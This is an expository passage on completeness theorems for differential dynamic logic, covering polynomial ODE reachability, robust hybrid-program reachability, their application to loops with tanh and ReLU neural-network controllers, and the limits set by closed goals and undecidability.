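When a proof search fails, the statement may be false, the search may have been too short, or the statement may be true but have no proof in dL. Two completeness theorems rule out the last possibility for large classes of arrival statements.

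The theorem of Platzer and Qian is about a single polynomial differential equation with rational coefficients. Let C be a compact set of starts, T a rational deadline and O an open goal, with C and O described by polynomial inequalities, and suppose that the solution from every start in C lasts until T. If the formula

C ∧ t = 0 → ⟨x' = f(x), t' = 1 & t ≤ T⟩ O

is valid, then dL can prove it, and an algorithm can construct the proof.

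The proof uses polynomials p(x₀, t), which ordinary numerical methods can make as close as desired to the true solution from each start x₀. Platzer and Qian show that dL can prove how close such a polynomial is, whichever method produced it. Because the goal is open, each solution reaches a point inside it at some positive distance from its edge. Because C is compact, one such distance works for all starts. A polynomial with an error smaller than this distance must also reach a point inside the goal at some positive distance from the edge. An algorithm can decide whether it does, because this is a statement of real arithmetic.

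*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) extends completeness to hybrid programs with loops and no deadline, for formulas written in a restricted form. Conclusions may use only strict inequalities such as x < 0.1, and assumptions may use only non-strict ones such as x ≤ 1. Tests and domain constraints under a diamond count as conclusions, so they must be strict. Variables in "for all" statements must be bounded. Box formulas may appear inside the claim only if they contain no loops and their motion is bounded. Every valid formula of this form with no free variables has a dL proof.

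The restrictions ensure that a true claim stays true under sufficiently small changes to the state. This makes it possible to replace a differential equation with Euler steps of length h while tracking a bound ε on the accumulated error. After each step, the new bound is

(1 + hℓ) · ε + ½ℓmh²,

where m limits the rate of change and ℓ limits how strongly that rate depends on the state. If the approximation enters the goal with a margin larger than ε, the true solution is in the goal too. Loops become finite by compactness. If every start in a compact set reaches the goal after some number of passes, one number is large enough for all of them. Repeating these reductions leaves only arithmetic.

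A guaranteed proof can be very long. For the running plant with u = −2, a start at x = 1 and the goal x < 0.1, the error formula with m = 8.3 and ℓ = 6.5 requires about 1,100 Euler steps. The staging set proof of the same fact takes a few lines. KeYmaera X does not yet have a tactic for the new method.

### Loops that contain a network

Neither theorem mentions neural networks, but both apply to some loops that contain one.

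Under continuous feedback, a tanh network fits Platzer and Qian's theorem after a small adjustment. Giving each neuron its own variable turns the loop into a polynomial equation, and weights stored as floating-point numbers are rational. But at the start, the variable z must equal tanh(x), which no polynomial formula expresses exactly. The adjustment is to replace this condition with a thin band around the curve z = tanh(x). If the loop reaches an open goal by time T from every point on the curve, it also does so from every point in a thin enough band, so the statement about the band is true and has a proof.

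ReLU networks are harder to handle under continuous feedback. Platzer and Qian's theorem does not cover the differential equation, because it is not polynomial at the kink. Abou El Wafa and Platzer allow only strict domain constraints under a diamond, so a run could never cross from x > 0 to x < 0.

In a sampled loop, a ReLU network can stand inside a box, where non-strict tests are allowed. For the biased neuron, this box is

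[(?x ≥ 0; u := −3/2 − x/2) ∪ (?x ≤ 0; u := −3/2)].

Both branches give the same output at x = 0, so nothing is lost. The plant's motion for one cycle, including the test ?t = 0.1, can also go in a box, with the bound |x| ≤ 2. A second box formula, that |x| stays strictly below 2, rules out blow-up. Nesting seven such cycles gives a formula expressing that the loop takes every starting x between 0.1 and 1 to x < 0.1. This formula satisfies all the restrictions, so it must have a proof.

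The number of cycles must be fixed because loops can't appear inside a box, but this is less restrictive than it seems. Because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with the state, a single number of cycles is enough for every start in a compact set if each start leads to a state in an open goal at some reading. The same is true of a network that picks the highest-scoring action, provided the loop reaches the goal whichever action it takes in a tie.

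For networks of realistic size, this guarantee is only theoretical. The proof may have to distinguish up to 2ⁿ cases in every cycle for a network with n neurons. Mosaic uses a network verifier for this case analysis. A short proof with a variant and an output condition may exist, but the completeness theorems don't help find it.

### Where the guarantee ends

Both theorems require open goals. A point that circles the origin according to u' = −v, v' = u, starting at (0.6, −0.8), reaches the goal u ≥ 1 only at (1, 0), and the slightest push inward would make it miss. dL can still prove that the point reaches this goal, because u² + v² stays equal to 1 and v rises at a rate of at least 0.6 until it reaches 0, when u must be 1. But no theorem guarantees such a proof for every goal of this kind.

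Platzer and Qian explain why extending their theorem to compact goals would be difficult. Mathematicians do not know whether an algorithm can decide if the solution of a polynomial differential equation touches a given plane before time T. If every true statement of this form had a dL proof, such an algorithm would exist. It would search for a proof while computing the solution more and more precisely. If the solution touches the plane, the search eventually finds a proof. If it does not, the computation eventually becomes precise enough to detect the gap between them.

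The theorems also don't cover unbounded sets of starting states, because there may be no single deadline that works for all of them. For example, x' = −1 takes every starting state to x < 0, but the time depends on the starting state. dL proves this easily with a variant, so a statement can still be provable when no completeness theorem covers it.

The limit is stricter for claims about unlimited time, such as that a system never enters a region or never leaves its goal. Invariants can prove many of these claims, but no method can prove all the true ones. Polynomial differential equations can simulate any computer program, so one can build a system whose solution enters a certain open region exactly when the program halts. If a proof system could prove every true claim that such a solution never enters its region, one could decide whether any program halts by running it and searching for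 a proof of non-arrival at the same time, until one of them succeeded. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.
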